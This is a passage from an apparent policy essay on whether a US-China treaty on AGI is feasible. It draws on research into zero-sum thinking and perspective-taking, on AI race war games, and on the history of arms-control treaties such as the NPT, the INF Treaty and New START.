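When somebody pays $2 for a chocolate bar, economists infer that both buyer and seller gain, because each prefers what they receive to what they give up. In *Win–win denial*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2021) described simple purchases like this one and asked participants whether each party ended up better or worse off. Across twelve studies, including eight in the supplement, they found that people often deny that both sides benefit. The table gives some answers from the first study, taken from the supplement. The percentages imply a sample of about 86 people.

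| Purchase | Both gain | Seller gains, buyer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Haircut, $15 | 60.5% | 19.8% |
| Shirt, $30 | 53.5% | 38.4% |
| Toyota, $33,000 | 52.3% | 39.5% |
| Chocolate bar, $2 | 46.5% | 27.9% |
| Olive oil, $8 | 46.5% | 34.9% |

On average, participants thought that a man who bought a Toyota was no better off afterward. If people miss the mutual benefit of a car sale, they could easily miss it in an arms agreement. Still, about half of them got each example right, and buying a car or olive oil, unlike negotiating an arms agreement, doesn't involve any fear that the other side will attack.

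*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey on the subject. Between October 2020 and July 2023, about 20,400 US residents rated online how far they agreed with four statements. One was that when one country makes more money from international trade, the other generally makes less. The others made similar claims about ethnic groups, income classes, and citizens and non-citizens. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest (the correlations ran from 0.29 to 0.57), so there seems to be a general zero-sum outlook.

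Zero-sum thinking seems to form slowly. People were less zero-sum if their families had moved up the income ladder, going back as far as their great-grandparents, or if they had immigrant ancestors. They were more zero-sum if their ancestors had been enslaved. In the World Values Survey, which covers 72 countries, people who lived through faster economic growth in their first twenty years were less inclined to think that the rich get rich at others' expense. A seminar can't give people any of these experiences, though the findings are correlations and don't prove that the experiences caused the beliefs.

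Chinoy and colleagues found that more zero-sum Americans were more likely to favour spending on national defence. This is the most relevant result for rivalry between states, but they mention it only in passing and leave the explanation to future research. None of the four statements they used to measure zero-sum thinking is about security.

Zero-sum belief also depends on the subject. *The politics of zero-sum thinking* (Davidai and Ongis, 2019) opens with quotations from Bernie Sanders on billionaires waging war on working families and Donald Trump on Mexican immigrants taking American jobs. Chinoy and colleagues likewise found that Democrats were more zero-sum about trade, income and ethnicity, and Republicans more so about non-citizens. A senator could therefore be optimistic about economic life in general but strictly zero-sum about China, and a course aimed at the general outlook might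 not change the senator's view of China.

People also seem to care about a rival's gains without treating them as pure losses. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) reports a survey experiment run during the US-China trade war. When both countries stood to gain from trade, people wanted their own country to gain more. When the other country stood to lose, concern for the people who would lose offset that preference. In the earlier game, this suggests that the public's weight on a rival's gains is above zero in some situations but well below 1, at least for trade, though it could easily be different for security.

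### Seeing the rival's side

Anyone filling in Glenn's matrix has to imagine what the other country wants. Many international relations scholars have hoped that taking the other side's perspective would weaken the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive moves look threatening to the other. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested this with parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They looked for the habits of mind behind the dilemma and examined how perspective taking affected people's policy preferences.

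Research found security-dilemma thinking in both the United States and China, with more of it among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed what people wanted their government to do, but it often led them to favor escalation instead of cooperation. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) reports that in this research, the same action by the rival could provoke either escalation or de-escalation, depending on what respondents already believed about that rival.

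This could happen because people imagine Beijing's view using what they already believe about its motives. An American who thinks China is building AI mainly out of fear can imagine that fear and want to reassure it. One who thinks China wants to dominate Asia will picture plans for domination and want more weapons, even after doing the exercise conscientiously. This is a serious problem for Glenn, because the exercise is most likely to harden the views of the people he most needs to persuade.

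The average effect of perspective-taking is less settled. Quek's faculty page at the University of Hong Kong summarizes the study more cautiously, stating that perspective-taking "can backfire" when people perceive threats to their identities and goals. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reuses survey and experimental data from both countries, reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation in the South China Sea dispute. Nationalism consistently predicted hawkishness in the same data. The effect probably varies with the scenario and the respondents, which is a reason not to build a policy on it.

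Explaining the security dilemma doesn't seem to help much either. Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that are supposed to ease the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear increases the other's. None of these easily reduced the sense of threat. The last prompt is close to a one-minute version of the lesson Glenn wants universities to teach, though a full course might do better.

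The most encouraging experiment for Glenn is Casler and Groves's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, which asked nearly 5,000 Americans how much they supported the United States accepting treaty requirements either to cut carbon emissions or to stop developing and producing tactical nuclear weapons. Some first had to take the perspective of China's or India's leader. This changed support little overall but raised it considerably among independents and moderate Republicans. Democrats already liked cooperation more, so their support had less room to rise. Moderate Republicans are a useful group to persuade because treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But the experiment measured support in a survey, with no campaign against the treaty, and neither treaty was about AI.

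People may also misunderstand a rival even when they try hard to understand it. Landau-Wells asked half of a US sample of 839 people to explain why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and the other half to guess the reasons. Guessers who also thought the issue dangerous did better than chance. Those who didn't were right less often than chance, although their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first made no significant difference. An American official who considers American AI harmless may therefore struggle to work out why it frightens Beijing. The experiment was also an easy case, because participants were guessing about fellow Americans and nobody was trying to deceive them.

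A lack of skill at taking another's viewpoint doesn't obviously explain zero-sum thinking either. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a review for the US Army War College, describes an experiment in which students moved objects around a grid on the instructions of a "director" who could not see all of them. Of the American students, 65% moved the wrong object or had to ask what the director meant. Only one Chinese student did, and only once. (A similar test with British and Taiwanese participants found no such gap.) Yet Abbe also reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, so being good at working out what others can see evidently doesn't prevent a negative view of them.

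Abbe concludes that officials need "perspective seeking", which means looking for evidence about what the rival believes and revising their guesses. That seems right, and it is more demanding than empathy. For AI, it would mean reading Chinese technical and policy writing, talking to Chinese engineers, and asking what would change their minds. Few Americans speak Chinese, and travel between the two countries has fallen since 2020, which makes this harder.

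### War games of an AI race

Players in a war game act out a rivalry instead of giving opinions about it, as they would in a survey. In *Intelligence Rising*, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies from the two countries. Each turn covers about two years. The teams choose their policies and research without knowing what the others have chosen, and may keep their choices secret afterwards. All four are working towards radically transformative AI, the game's term for systems at roughly the level of AGI or beyond. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours in all.

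Most games had 8 to 12 players, from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. These players mostly raced, even though they knew more about the dangers than most politicians do.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. Facilitators could then secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

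Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that good outcomes usually required governments to bring their own companies under control first, through nationalisation in China or a public-private partnership in the United States. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several simulated years, and then signed agreements with strict verification. It also helped if each side promised to leave the other's system of government alone, since the loser of the race otherwise had reason to fear for its existence. Deals negotiated in a hurry near the end mostly failed. Even with a good agreement, a dice roll typically decided whether the finished AI was safe.

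The games are better evidence about how cooperation fails than about how often it would. The results are the recollections of three facilitators who also helped design the game and write the paper, and who filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules gave teams victory conditions, which by the paper's own account made the contest "implicitly" zero-sum, and a bad dice roll did not put the players' own lives at risk. None of the in-person games took place in China, and many players, mostly from Europe and the United States, were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The finding that "China" behaved more predictably than "the US" and took safety at least as seriously therefore mostly reflects how Westerners imagine China.

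Despite these flaws, the facilitators drew a lesson relevant to Glenn's remedy. They saw players' beliefs about AI change, but concluded that information and lobbying are not enough to change how governments and companies develop it, and that somebody has to change the incentives.

### Public opinion and its limits

Public opinion matters to a treaty partly because leaders worry about looking weak. Raw percentages from Chinese polls, such as the share of people who call America hostile, are hard to interpret because the government censors debate about foreign policy and people who disagree with the official line on the United States have good reason to keep quiet. Experiments are more reliable because they compare randomly assigned groups who face the same pressure, so a general habit of giving safe answers largely cancels out. For this reason, Kertzer and colleagues' results on perspective-taking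 within each country are probably more reliable than their finding that Chinese respondents are more prone to security-dilemma thinking than Americans.

The same question can also mean different things in the two countries. *What is a Patriot?* (Quek et al., 2024) found in parallel national surveys that most Chinese respondents understood patriotism as nationalism, while only about a third of Americans did. If a pollster asked whether patriots should support winning the AI race, the two publics would probably interpret the question differently.

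Chinese leaders may have more room to compromise than outsiders assume. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2018) describes a 2015 experiment in China that tested ways a leader might justify concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose when the leader cited China's peaceful identity, the harm conflict would do to its development, or mediation by the United Nations. It fell when the leader gave way to American military threats. If the same holds for AI, a convention negotiated through the UN would be easier for Chinese leaders to defend at home than a deal that Washington appeared to have forced on them with chip controls or threats of sabotage.

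*Win-Win Deescalation* (Quek and Koo, 2024) found that during the trade war the Chinese government could reduce public disapproval of backing down by presenting it as a win. But when the United States also claimed a win, it could undermine the Chinese government's effort, even if the United States was the side backing down. Glenn's joint resolution would need both governments to claim a win at once, so they would have to agree on what they say about the deal as well as on its terms.

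US policymakers may be misjudging voters. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, and an experiment showed that they also underestimated how much people respond to cues from international organisations. An official might therefore drop an AI treaty as unpopular when voters would have accepted it.

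### Whether leaders' beliefs matter

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary people rather than treaty negotiators, but that is less of a problem than it sounds. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compared 162 experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two. Groups were also just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices in the three large experiments reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022).

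There is also direct evidence that beliefs affect policy. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, studied 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and estimated how hawkish 1,134 of the people involved were. The more that hawks dominated a discussion, the likelier the president was to choose conflict, even allowing for the president's own leanings. Incentives can't be the whole story, then. The United States faced the same Soviet Union whoever was in the room, and who was in the room still made a difference. (Presidents might of course invite more hawks when they already expect to fight.)

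The importance of beliefs should also depend on the game, since changing them achieves little in a prisoner's dilemma but may be enough for cooperation in a stag hunt. Yoder and Haynes tested a model of the security dilemma in a laboratory and found that players cooperated less often than the model predicted and that cooperation was highly sensitive to their initial trust. Even in a stag hunt, each side has to expect the other to hold back, and a leader can believe that restraint would benefit both countries without expecting it from the rival. Inspections and a record of kept promises seem more likely to create that expectation than a general belief that both sides can gain.

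Glenn also proposes teaching synergetic analysis in schools of international affairs and business, but none of the experiments above tested such a course. Chinoy and colleagues found that more educated Americans are generally less zero-sum in their thinking, but people with postgraduate degrees, which such schools award, appeared slightly more zero-sum than the rest. The evidence for the postgraduate pattern is weak, and neither result shows how education affects zero-sum thinking, because people choose how long to study.

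The closest precedent is a course in thinking like an adversary, which the US Army taught at Fort Leavenworth until 2020. In one exercise, officers wrote down how they saw themselves and the other side, and how the other side saw them and itself. Abbe recommends reviving this sort of training, studying languages, hiring people from bicultural backgrounds, and slowing decisions down to leave time to catch mistakes.

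The advice about slowing down has some experimental support. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, in *Shooting from the Hip*, found that people thinking intuitively lean towards retaliation and standing firm, while people thinking carefully lean towards diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment with time pressure and an analysis of texts by American foreign policy elites during the Cold War. A course that taught officials to test their guesses about China and distrust their first reactions might therefore help. It would have to reach people already in office, and they could use it only in a crisis that gave them time to think.

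## What the history of arms-control treaties shows

Unlike participants in war games and survey experiments, governments that sign treaties have to live with the result. Since 1945 the United States has signed many treaties with a rival it deeply distrusted. This record partly supports Glenn. Rivals have repeatedly agreed to limits while remaining rivals, but they have hardly ever given up a technology that both expected to decide the contest between them.

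### Eleven cases compared

The table covers nine attempts to control weapons and two environmental agreements, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and the UN climate convention. Times run from the negotiating mandate or the start of formal talks to entry into force.

| Case | What each side wanted | What made agreement possible | How parties check compliance | Time to entry into force | Afterwards |
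|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | US: controls before it gave up its bombs. USSR: a ban on bombs first | Nothing did | A UN authority would have owned the uranium | Never | Soviet bomb in 1949, then an arms race |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Both: less fallout, fewer new nuclear powers | Leaving out underground tests | Their own instruments | 5 years (1958–63) | Testing moved underground |
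| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Both: no new nuclear states, above all West Germany for Moscow | US dropped a shared NATO nuclear force | International inspectors visit non-nuclear members | 4 years (1965–70) | Nearly every state joined; four outside it have the bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | US: a ban on weapons it had given up. USSR: no inspectors | Leaving out inspections | No routine checks | Almost 6 years (1969–75) | Large secret Soviet programme |
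| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | US: a halt to the Soviet missile build-up. USSR: equal status, no American missile shield | Spy satellites and rough parity | Satellites | 3 years (1969–72) | More warheads on each missile; US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Each: removal of the other's medium-range missiles | Gorbachev accepted inspections and unequal cuts | Inspections, plus a permanent watch at one factory on each side | 6½ years (1981–88) | 2,692 missiles destroyed; US left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
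| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Both superpowers: an end to ageing stockpiles. Others: chemical trade | End of the Cold War, help from industry | Inspections of military sites and private plants | 17 years (1980–97) | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; Syria used gas after joining |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Nuclear powers: a freeze on rivals' designs. India: a deadline for disarmament | End of the Cold War; a vote to bypass India's veto | A worldwide network of sensors | Not in force after 30 years | Only North Korea tested openly in the 25 years after 1998 |
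| New START, 2010 | US: a view of Russian forces. Russia: parity with a richer rival | Earlier treaties to copy | Data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year | Under 2 years (2009–11) | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in February 2026 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | US: cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals. European producers: slower cuts | The ozone hole, and substitutes | National reports and air samples | 2 years (1986–89) | Members phased out about 99% of the chemicals |
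| UN climate convention, 1992 | Island states and Europe: binding cuts. US: none. Poorer states: money | Leaving out binding cuts | National reports | 3 years (1990–94) | Emissions rose by more than half |

The nine treaties that entered into force took a median of a little over four years. Glenn's original ten years therefore looks pessimistic for the treaty itself, while the three years he now allows would match the fastest cases: New START and the ABM Treaty, which had only two parties each, and the Montreal Protocol, which followed several years of work on a framework convention.

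The climate convention is the nearest match for what Glenn wants. It is a framework convention negotiated under a General Assembly mandate, and the talks went quickly because the drafters left binding emissions cuts for later. The Montreal Protocol also grew out of a framework convention, and it worked. But a handful of companies made most of the chemicals it restricted, and DuPont, the largest, expected to sell the substitutes. AI also has only a few leading developers, but nobody is offering them a substitute for AGI.

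### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution created a UN Atomic Energy Commission. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials seriously considered giving them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes what happened next.

A State Department committee asked a group of experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for a plan. The group decided that inspecting national programmes could never be enough. It proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium mines, refineries and dangerous plants. The authority would give countries only "denatured" fuel, which was meant to be unusable in bombs, though denaturing of this kind turned out to be technically impossible. It would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme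 collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

President Truman then gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier who knew little about atomic matters, largely because Congress trusted him. Truman soon regretted it. Baruch left mining and refining to private industry and added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, that no member of the Security Council could veto. He also made a survey of Soviet uranium the first step, so the United States could have read the survey and walked away having given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

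Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a treaty that would require every state to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. At the time, only the United States had any bombs. In December 1946 ten states voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

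Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and would not let foreign inspectors in. Many American officials wanted to keep their monopoly, and by the middle of 1946 each government was negotiating mainly to make the other look bad. The same officials expected the monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

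The most useful part of this history for anyone drafting a convention on AGI is the order of steps. Every stage of a disarmament plan helps one side more than the other, and the side that goes first has to trust the other to continue. A modern Baruch Plan might begin with a census of China's AI chips while American companies kept their best models secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux's similar warning that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead.

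Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better plan would have succeeded. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of military power. The United States and China are at least closer to a balance in AI today than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946, when only the United States had any. That should make an even bargain easier to find.

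### How two rivals wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the closest precedent for Glenn's joint resolution. It commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and states with nuclear weapons not to transfer them. Ireland raised the idea at the UN in 1959. The United States and the Soviet Union both liked it but took most of the following decade to agree on a text.

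A dispute over West Germany's part in a proposed NATO nuclear force stalled talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for almost three years. The United States had proposed the force in December 1960, beginning with five missile submarines, to reassure allies who might otherwise build their own bombs. The American president would have kept control of the weapons through coded locks. *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025) explains that later plans for crews of mixed nationality alarmed the Soviet Union, because West German sailors would work beside the missiles less than twenty years after the Second World War.

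The Pentagon thought the proposed NATO nuclear force was redundant and suggested giving allies a say in nuclear planning instead. Washington eventually dropped the force. In return, Moscow tolerated a smaller arrangement in which the United States kept its own nuclear bombs on allied soil and trained allies to use them in a war. Neither government got what it had first asked for, and the Americans had to bargain with their allies as well as with the Soviets. Washington would likewise have to negotiate over AI with both China and its own partners, since the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all make essential parts of the chip supply.

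In November 1965 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution backing a treaty. On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted what the United Nations yearbook calls "identical but separate drafts" to a committee of eighteen nations in Geneva, which they chaired together. Both governments had left the article on inspections blank. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), Western European governments already inspected each other's reactors and did not want the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) doing it too. A compromise took months, while Mexico and other states pushed for an article on disarmament.

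The Geneva committee could endorse a text only unanimously. The Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, told the Americans that he saw no problem in finding a way around this, according to a footnote to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. The two chairmen could report the treaty to the Assembly themselves, and a United Nations record from early 1968 shows that delegates expected it to go forward under the chairmen's signatures. The Assembly won several amendments and on 12 June 1968 voted to commend the treaty, with 95 states in favour. It opened for signature on 1 July and entered into force in March 1970. Throughout this period, Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides in the Vietnam War.

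So two hostile powers can write a treaty together and take it to the Assembly, much as Glenn hopes. But the United States and the Soviet Union bargained privately for years before they brought a nearly finished text there in 1968. If Washington and Beijing sponsored a resolution before settling their main differences, they would be where the superpowers were in 1965, with that bargaining still to do.

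The bigger difference is that the NPT mostly restrained other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union, which drafted it, kept their arsenals and promised only to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance of world politics. An exact copy for AI would let American and Chinese companies keep working on AGI and forbid everyone else to build it. Other governments would object, as they did in 1968, when Brazil called the NPT an affront to its sovereignty and Italians complained of "second-class status". Glenn's convention has to bind its two sponsors, which is much harder.

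Experts still disagree about whether the NPT worked. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence in the mid-1960s saw up to fifteen countries with reasons to build the bomb. The Archive counts only five that later did, including South Africa, which then gave it up. Two Norwegian analysts it quotes think the number would have been much higher without the treaty. The political scientist Etel Solingen gives the treaty some credit but thinks leaders' concern for their own political survival may have mattered more.

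### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to arms control because inspections reveal too much. Fear of cheating can't be the full explanation, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But a visit that shows a base has no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

In their model, one state might arm secretly and the other watches it. Let *λ* be the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and *τ* the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Arming costs *k* and brings a gain of *G* if it works. The deal saves the two states *S* in total, which is the most the watching state could offer as a reward for honesty and withdraw as a punishment. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal can hold if

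[*λ* + *τ*(1−*λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

With invented values of 10 for *S*, 50 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the watcher needs to catch one failed attempt in three if each round of cheating has a 10% chance of success. At 20%, it needs to catch seven in eight. At 25%, even perfect detection isn't enough. The faster a state can turn cheating into a decisive advantage, the better the monitoring has to be.

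Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships in the 1920s and 1930s but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so ordinary spying was enough to check compliance. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch quickly to bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors everywhere. The British government refused such inspections. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and inspections would have shown France how little a British promise of help was worth.

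In the 1990s, inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact coup plotters. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took the obstruction as proof that it was hiding weapons, though it no longer had any.

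Disagreement over inspections also shaped the test bans. In early 1963 Kennedy wanted seven inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Khrushchev offered three. They couldn't agree, so they banned only the tests that each could detect from outside, and both countries went on testing underground until the early 1990s. Negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention avoided the argument by leaving inspections out. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union began expanding a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. Moscow blamed bad meat, and only in 1992 did President Boris Yeltsin admit that the military was responsible.

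The INF Treaty gives more hope. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites couldn't count them, and the Americans first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". They then realised they couldn't accept the same from Soviet inspectors. In the second round of talks, they proposed permanent monitoring at a single factory, using a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals opposed inspections mostly to protect themselves from embarrassment. The sensor and the change of mind about risk were enough to make inspections acceptable, though it took six years.

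Coe and Vaynman suggest other solutions, including better remote sensing and a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state has complied. They also expect open societies to find arms control easier because outsiders can learn more about them without inspections, but China is not an open society. On this account, a convention on AGI depends heavily on whether engineers can build an equivalent of the missile sensor for data centres.

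### What happens after signature

Every multilateral treaty in the table that entered into force is still in force, but none of the two-party treaties is. Glenn could use this to argue for a convention over a two-party deal with Beijing. A two-party treaty ends when one party leaves, whereas the NPT survived North Korea's departure. But the difference is partly due to the two-party treaties limiting the weapons the great powers cared about most.

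New START's warhead limits outlasted its inspections by almost six years. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty over Western support for Ukraine. But Putin promised to respect the warhead limits, and the United States also continued to abide by them (Breaking Defense, 2026).

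Putin offered in September 2025 to keep New START's limits for another year. President Trump said this sounded like a "good idea", but his government never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. In late September 2026, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

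Trump wants a new nuclear arms treaty that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) attributes China's reluctance to its smaller arsenal of just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. A state that is behind has good reason to refuse a freeze, whether on warheads or on AI. On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes one possible change, which is that Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

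The Comprehensive Test Ban has the opposite history. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nuclear testing almost stopped even though the treaty has no legal force, but the norm is under strain, since the United States now accuses China of having resumed tests. Requiring American and Chinese ratification of an AGI convention would likewise let either country block it for decades, but without that requirement, the convention might enter into force with neither country in it.

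Steven Hoffman and colleagues tested treaties more broadly in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in PNAS in 2022. Hoffman explains on the Democracy Without Borders website that the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects in numbers. They pooled results from the 82 better studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Of the features that negotiators can choose, such as reporting rules or a secretariat, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make other treaties more effective. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise governments to use such mechanisms.

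These figures weaken the case for a convention that relies on good intentions, but they may understate how well arms control works. Researchers study only those of the world's more than 250,000 treaties for which they can find data. Many studies also compare members with non-members, which misses any effect a treaty has on both. The United States never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but has not held an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so such a comparison would count its restraint as evidence against the treaty. Hoffman's team also found that successful treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal, and that they do so early on.

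The advice on enforcement is also hard to apply to great powers. Baruch wanted punishments that no veto could block, which was one of the terms Moscow rejected. If the United States or China broke an AI treaty, the most likely penalty would be that the other stopped complying too. The threat of that can be enough to deter cheating, as in the repeated game described earlier, but only if violations are detected quickly. The Montreal Protocol took a gentler approach by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Members of an AI convention could restrict trade in chips in a similar way, though the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would have to agree to it first.

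### Whether AI is too different

Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways AI differs from the early atomic bomb, most of which make control harder. One is that private companies build AI, while governments owned nuclear technology in its first decades. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that bodies like the UN are often ill-suited to direct participation by companies, and that there is no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. The chemical weapons treaty suggests that private ownership need not prevent control. It binds states, which pass laws that bind companies, and inspectors regularly visit private chemical plants. Industry groups helped write the inspection rules to protect their secrets and reputation. Whether AI companies would do the same probably depends on whether they expect the rules to bind their foreign competitors.

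Civilian value is a more serious difficulty. Nuclear bombs have no everyday use, and the NPT could offer help with nuclear power to states that gave them up. AGI is general-purpose by definition, so the dangerous product and the useful one may be the same. In this respect it looks like interwar aviation, which governments failed to control. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could in principle have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to verify, but the cost to the civilian economy would have been absurd. A pause on the most advanced AI would be a milder version of such a ban, and its economic cost would grow as more industries came to depend on new models.

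Software is also easy to copy. A country that gives up a tonne of uranium no longer has it, but a company can delete a model and keep a copy on a few drives. The nearest precedent is the biological weapons treaty, the worst case in the table, because microbes copy themselves and a laboratory needs little space. The usual answer is to control the hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concentrates on rules for AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because such rules look relatively easy to verify. Controlling hardware helps govern the training of new models, but it does much less about a dangerous model that has already leaked, and it stops working if developers learn to train such models on ordinary computers.

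A nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, while a training run looks like any other heavy use of a data centre. Hiroshima had also shown everyone the danger before the UN talks began, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe think the accident risks of AI can seem subtle or fantastic. Ozone loss was invisible too, but scientists measured it, and governments acted before many people had been hurt. In 2018, air samples also revealed that somebody was releasing a banned chemical. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. There is not yet an agreed measurement of AI's danger comparable to the ozone readings.

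AI changes so quickly that even if a convention took only four years to enter into force, any technical threshold in it could already be out of date. SALT I shows the risk of relying on fixed limits. It froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides added warheads. The Montreal Protocol is easier to update, because its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a vote that binds everyone, without a new round of ratifications. An AGI convention could sensibly adopt the same procedure, although the US Senate might object to giving other countries such power over American AI companies.

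The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI seems to be how much a country gains from having more, though this has had less attention than other differences. Once a country can destroy its enemy even after being attacked, more bombs add little, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. If there isn't one, a government will always have something to gain from more, and the nuclear treaties of the 1970s and 1980s are a poor guide. The ABM Treaty is a partial exception, since both sides limited missile defences they were still developing because each feared what a race would lead to.

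Some differences may make AI easier to control by treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than the Americans and Soviets had in 1946, and that their interests were less completely opposed.

### What a handful of cases can prove

The record suggests that arms-control agreements between rivals are possible, but that they are rare and tend not to last. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because the United States wants stability while its adversaries want to overturn the existing order. The INF Treaty is a clear counterexample. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did, while American inspectors watched.

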